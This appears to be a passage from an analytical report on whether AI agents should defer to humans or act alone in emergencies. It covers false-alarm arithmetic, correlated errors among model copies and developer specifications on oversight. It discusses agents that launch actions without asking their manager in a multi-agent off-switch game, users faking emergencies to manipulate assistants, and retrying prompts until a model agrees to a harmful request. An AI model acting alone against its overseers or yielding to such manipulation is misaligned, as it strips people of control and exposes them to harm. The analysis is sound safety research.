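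Without time pressure, using a fast model's confidence to decide when to ask a larger model for help worked only if that confidence helped predict whether the fast model was right. On 600 recorded decisions, the best fast model agreed with a rule-based expert 56% of the time. Agreement rose to 75% when the larger model took over the 30% of decisions about which the fast one was least confident, 15 percentage points higher than when it took over the same number at random. For two other fast models, which were slightly more accurate on their own, selecting by confidence did no better than selecting at random, because their confidence hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones. The gain was also smaller when Bailo shuffled the order of the possible answers.

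In the live games, thinking helped much less. When the larger model had some basic knowledge of the game and its plans stayed in force for a while, the information behind a plan was typically 9 to 29 seconds old by the time the plan took effect. The Boeing's crew had 36 seconds over Überlingen, so such a delay would have taken a quarter to four fifths of their time.

Bailo also tried a version with the same triggers but no reasoning, in which the player explored whenever a trigger went off. This player covered as much of the map as the best version with reasoning and opened slightly more doors. It also died about twice as often, but with only three games per version, that difference could be chance. No version reached the exit.

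The larger model's mistakes were often about facts that more thought couldn't supply. Bailo had told it that some doors need keys, and in 17 of the 25 cases where a closed door stopped a plan, the model wrongly concluded that it needed a key. Nothing in the game information showed whether a door was locked, and trying the handle would have been a faster way to find out than reasoning.

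## Deciding the rule in advance instead of each case

An agent that has no time to ask or think can still follow a rule that people chose beforehand. One argument for such rules is that the same AI model may hold millions of conversations or run hundreds of plants, and it will tend to act the same way in all cases that look alike. Developers should therefore ask which policy does best across all of those cases, including the ones where the signs of danger are misleading.

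This makes no difference if the agent's estimates are calibrated and each case has separate consequences. The expected loss of a policy is then the sum of the expected losses in the individual cases, so an agent that chooses well each time is already following the best policy. The argument for rules needs something to break that link, and it relies on four premises:

- Many copies of the model follow the same policy.
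- The copies tend to make the same errors.
- People can fake emergencies.
- The agent often can't check what people tell it.

All four are plausible for a chatbot that has only a user's words as evidence, but less plausible for the plant's agent, which has its own sensors and may be the only one of its kind.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose an AI assistant holds a million conversations, and 10 of them involve a true emergency. The assistant recognises 99% of the true emergencies and wrongly sees one in 0.1% of the other conversations. On average it raises 9.9 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so the share of alarms that are real is:

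9.9/(9.9 + 1,000) ≈ 1%

Perfect detection would add only 0.1 true alarms, so it would hardly change the share of alarms that are real. For half of the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 100,000.

A calibrated assistant would account for how rare emergencies are and put the chance of a real one at about 1% after an alarm. The danger is an assistant that sees convincing signs and puts the chance at 99%. It would be wrong about nearly every alarm, and nothing in a single conversation would reveal the mistake.

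Suppose a response prevents a loss of B in a real emergency and causes a loss of H in a false alarm. It does more good than harm only if 9.9B is greater than 1,000H, so B must be more than about 101 times H. Giving someone the number of the emergency services passes this test easily, because it takes a few seconds to read and could save a life. Sending the police to someone's home may well fail it. The assistant would send them to about 1,000 homes where nothing was wrong, and the handcuffed teenager in Baltimore shows that a police response to a false alarm can cause serious harm.

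Even a response that takes little effort can do harm that is easy to miss. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, discusses a rule to recommend professional help whenever a conversation turns to emotional topics. It warns that a model trained to follow this rule even when doing so doesn't help the person might learn that it cares more about covering itself than about the people it talks to. So the calculation supports giving an emergency number after an alarm, but not in every conversation.

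A second check can make a stronger response reasonable. If an independent reviewer with the same error rates checked every alarm, about 9.8 true alarms and one false alarm would remain, so 91% would be real. A second copy of the same model might add almost nothing, because whatever misled the first copy would probably mislead the second.

### Faked emergencies

Suppose developers reduce accidental false alarms a hundredfold, to 10 in a million conversations, but 100 other users invent emergencies that convince the assistant as often as real ones do. Those stories add 99 false alarms, so only about 8% of all alarms are real. Further improvements in accuracy may not help much, because people design these stories to look like real emergencies.

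The number of people who invent emergencies depends on how the assistant responds. Nobody gains much by tricking a chatbot into giving them an emergency phone number, but if the chatbot could send armed police to an address, someone could use it against an enemy. An agent that decides each case separately treats the number of fake emergencies as fixed, but developers can change that number through the policy they choose. Askell and colleagues say firm rules make most sense in three situations: when their absence would give people a reason to manipulate the model, when errors are so severe that people need to be able to predict and evaluate what the model does, and when the model's own judgement may not be robust enough.

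An attacker can also exploit a rule. If an attacker learns that certain readings always make the plant's agent stop the plant, the attacker can stop it by faking those readings. If the agent is not allowed to stop the plant without the engineer's approval, an attacker who wants to destroy the plant can keep the agent from stopping it by cutting the line to the engineer.

### When one mistaken agent is enough

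*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) examines groups in which any one member can take an action that affects everyone. For example, several scientists might each be able to publish a method for making a dangerous virus. Even if they all mean well, the method becomes public as soon as one of them wrongly decides that publishing would do more good than harm.

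Suppose five agents each have a 10% chance of wrongly judging a harmful action to be good. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them acts is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. Bostrom and colleagues conclude that well-meaning agents in this position should be less willing to act alone than their own judgement suggests. They could, for instance, discuss the decision first or leave it to the group.

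The numbers change if the agents are copies of one model and always make the same errors.

| Chance of a wrong action | Five independent agents | Five copies with identical errors |
|---|---|---|
| By at least one agent | 41% | 10% |
| By a majority | 0.9% | 10% |
| By all five | 0.001% | 10% |

When copies of an AI all make the same errors, they avoid the unilateralist's curse, because five copies are no more likely than one to include a mistaken agent. But voting among them is also useless. If each agent has a 10% chance of being mistaken, a majority vote among five independent agents would reduce the chance of a mistake to 0.9%, while a vote among five copies would leave it at 10%.

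Identical errors can also cause all the harm at once. Suppose one model runs 1,000 power plants, and a harmless storm produces readings that the model has a 10% chance of mistaking for a cooling failure at each plant. If the errors are independent, about 100 plants shut down, but if they are identical, there is a 10% chance that all 1,000 shut down together. The average is 100 in both cases, but an electricity grid that can manage without 100 plants might collapse without 1,000. An agent that assigns the same loss to every shutdown ignores this risk, and its designers are better placed to account for it.

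Real models fall somewhere between the two columns. Even models from different companies often made the same wrong predictions in the study by Kaddour and colleagues, and copies of a single model are probably even more alike. But a model's answers can vary between attempts, as they did in the urology tests, so copies don't always agree. This randomness can make the curse apply again. If a model wrongly agrees to a harmful request 10% of the time, a user who tries it in five separate conversations has a 41% chance of getting the model to agree at least once.

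### Agents that act because of each other

Agents can also stop deferring to humans because of what other agents might do. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) extends the off-switch game to two agents and shows that agents that would each wait for a human when alone may both act when together.

In their example, each agent controls an advertising campaign, and one manager oversees both. She knows what each campaign is worth but sometimes chooses the worse option. Each agent expects its own campaign to gain 0.48 on average and the other to lose 0.48. If both campaigns run, they split the budget 40/60. The first agent's expected gains are:

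| First agent's choice | Second agent launches | Second agent waits | Second agent switches off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | −0.10 | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Wait | −0.18 | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| Switch off | −0.48 | 0.01 | 0 |

The first agent does slightly better by waiting if the second is off, but does better by launching if the second launches or waits. If the first agent waited in those cases, the manager might run only the other campaign, which the first agent expects to lose money. The second agent also does better by launching if the first launches, so both launch without asking the manager.

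The problem disappears if the value of both actions together is exactly the sum of their separate values. Each agent's choice then doesn't change the value of the other's, so agents that would wait alone also wait together, however many there are. But a small departure from that sum can change what an agent does. In one of the paper's examples, an agent waits unless it expects its action to gain more than 0.5. An agent that expects a gain of 0.4 waits when alone, but a bonus of 0.15 for both agents acting raises its expected gain to 0.55, so it acts. The condition may often fail in emergencies, since two agents that both shut down power plants can do more than twice the harm of one.

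An earlier version of the paper describes a crisis in which AI systems in two countries detect a threat to undersea cables. If both systems wait for their governments, each country gets a payoff of 6. If both act, each gets 3. If only one acts, its country gets 4 and the other gets 2. Agrawal and colleagues point out that the outcome is stable if both wait or both act. With these payoffs, a system should wait only if it estimates at least a one in three chance that the other will wait.

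A shared rule would help here. If both systems run the same policy, they either both wait, which scores 6, or both act, which scores 3, so waiting is better. But two rival governments would each need some way to confirm that the other's system follows the rule, and the model doesn't allow for communication or binding commitments. For developers, testing whether one agent defers isn't enough if it will work alongside others.

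### What developers prescribe

Anthropic generally prefers good judgement to strict rules. Askell and colleagues compare Claude to an experienced professional who doesn't need a rigid checklist, but also list a few things it should never do. They make a partial exception for human oversight. Claude should not undermine the ability of the appropriate people to stop or correct it, even if it is confident in its reasoning and undermining them seems ethically right. They give this priority because training is imperfect and a model could have mistaken views that no one has noticed. Claude is still supposed to weigh this priority together with its others, so it isn't absolute in the way Nayebi's weights are.

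When someone's life is in danger, Anthropic wants Claude to take the small step of pointing users to emergency services or basic safety information, even if the business that deploys it has told it to stick to other subjects. The standard for drastic action is much stricter. If Claude objects to something, it should mainly decline to take part. Anthropic also wants it, for now, to rule out reporting serious wrongdoing to outsiders without authorisation, because its judgement isn't good enough yet and mistakes could do great harm. If Claude has a question during a long task and nobody is available, it should look for a way to reach someone, keep its choices reversible and carry on with other work, but be especially careful before doing anything destructive.

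OpenAI puts more weight on instructions. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI explains that it doesn't want its models to pursue the benefit of humanity on their own initiative. They should follow a chain of command, from OpenAI to developers to users, even when some people dislike the result in a particular case, because otherwise OpenAI would be settling moral questions for everyone. The October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, makes exceptions only for specific categories of harmful instructions (OpenAI, 2025).

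The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec was close to Anthropic's position on imminent danger. Under it, the model should share safety resources and general advice, but never contact the authorities without the user's explicit permission. OpenAI revised the Model Spec in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now need good judgement for situations their instructions don't cover, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. Minimising harm now includes considering the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

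In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compares the versions and finds them similar in practice. He reports that models must support attempts to correct them or shut them down, and should flag any disagreement. A model should warn a user who is about to make a mistake, but not decide for them. It must also treat the side effects of its actions as real, even when the situation looks like a test. Otherwise, in an emergency, an agent that suspects a drill might take risks with a real plant. However, OpenAI moved its general guidance on controlling side effects to a level that users can override, which Mowshowitz regrets.

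Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published in September 2026, is the strictest of the three about following rules. It ranks human control above finishing a task and requires a model to fail a task rather than work around a rule. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training.

All three companies want their models to accept a human's order to stop, but an emergency may come without any order. If the engineer doesn't answer, the plant's agent has nobody to obey, and it can't keep its choices reversible if continuing could destroy the plant and stopping could cut off a hospital. Failing the task doesn't settle the matter either. If the task is to produce power, the agent fails it by stopping, but if the task is to keep the hospital supplied, stopping may be the worst thing it can do. Because these norms are general, a plant's operators have to write their own rule for when an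 engineer doesn't answer. Anthropic notes that its constitution doesn't fully fit some models with specialised uses.

### When the rule forbids the right action

One objection to a fixed rule is that it will sometimes forbid an act that would have saved lives. In 1956, the philosopher J. J. C. Smart called it "rule worship" to follow a rule when breaking it would do more good. Askell and colleagues accept part of this objection, warning that rules often fail to anticipate a situation and can do harm when people follow them rigidly. They also insist that being unhelpful is never automatically safe.

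The objection gets stronger as agents improve. In the million conversations, suppose a drastic response prevents a loss of 1 in a real emergency and causes a loss of 0.05 in a false alarm. With 1,000 false alarms, the response prevents losses of 9.9 and causes losses of 50, so a rule against it avoids a net loss of about 40. With 10 false alarms, the response still prevents losses of 9.9 but causes losses of 0.5, so the rule leads to a net loss of 9.4. The rule stops being worthwhile when false alarms occur in fewer than about 1 in 5,000 conversations.

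In the plant example, suppose a rule requires the agent to always ask the engineer, with d = 0.1, and the agent gives half of all warnings a 2% chance of being real and the other half a 50% chance. If those estimates are right, an agent without the rule asks at 2% and stops at 50%. Its average loss is 0.58, compared with 0.85 under the rule. If the estimates are noise and every warning really has a 26% chance, the average loss is 0.93 without the rule and still 0.85 with it. The rule therefore lowers the average loss by 0.08 when the estimates are noise, but raises it by 0.27, more than three times as much, when they are right.

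Defenders of rules can reply that the agent has to recognise the case in which breaking the rule would save lives. In the original example, the assistant raises about 1,010 alarms. Each looks to it like such a case, but only about 10 are. The rule does forbid those 10 good actions, but an agent that can't tell them from the other 1,000 can't take only the good ones.

### Exceptions and wider limits

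Designers can list exceptions to a rule in advance, as the aviation authorities did when they let pilots ignore an automatic instruction that would endanger the aircraft. At the plant, the agent might need permission to stop unless two sensors of different designs both show overheating and the engineer hasn't answered within two minutes. Other people can check both conditions afterwards, and neither depends on the agent's estimate of the danger. An exception for cases where the agent is very sure would protect much less, because an overconfident agent is very sure too often.

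Each exception still gives an attacker something to imitate, although two different sensors are harder to fake than a message. The designers also have to think of each exception beforehand, so a list of them will help least in a new kind of emergency.

Developers can also start with strict limits and loosen them as the agent builds a good record. Anthropic says its priority on oversight suits the current period of AI development, and it intends to give its models more autonomy as trust in them grows. A chatbot could build a record quickly. It would need about 15,000 ordinary conversations in a row without a false alarm to show with 95% confidence that its false alarm rate is below 1 in 5,000. It would need to catch 29 true emergencies in a row to show with the same confidence that it catches at least 90% of them, which would take about 3 million conversations at the rate above. A single plant,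 by contrast, may never have 29 real failures of the same kind.

The record also has to include evidence of how the agent acts. While the limits are in force, developers can only record what the agent would have done, and Pochampally's tests showed that a model's judgements can be a poor guide to its actions. Developers should therefore give the agent the same choices in realistic simulations, and test it again whenever they replace the underlying model.

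A record from the restricted period would also contain few faked emergencies, since nobody gains much by fooling an agent that isn't allowed to do anything drastic. More would come once the developers widened the limits. That is a reason to widen them in small steps, starting with actions that people can reverse, and to keep the ability to narrow them again.
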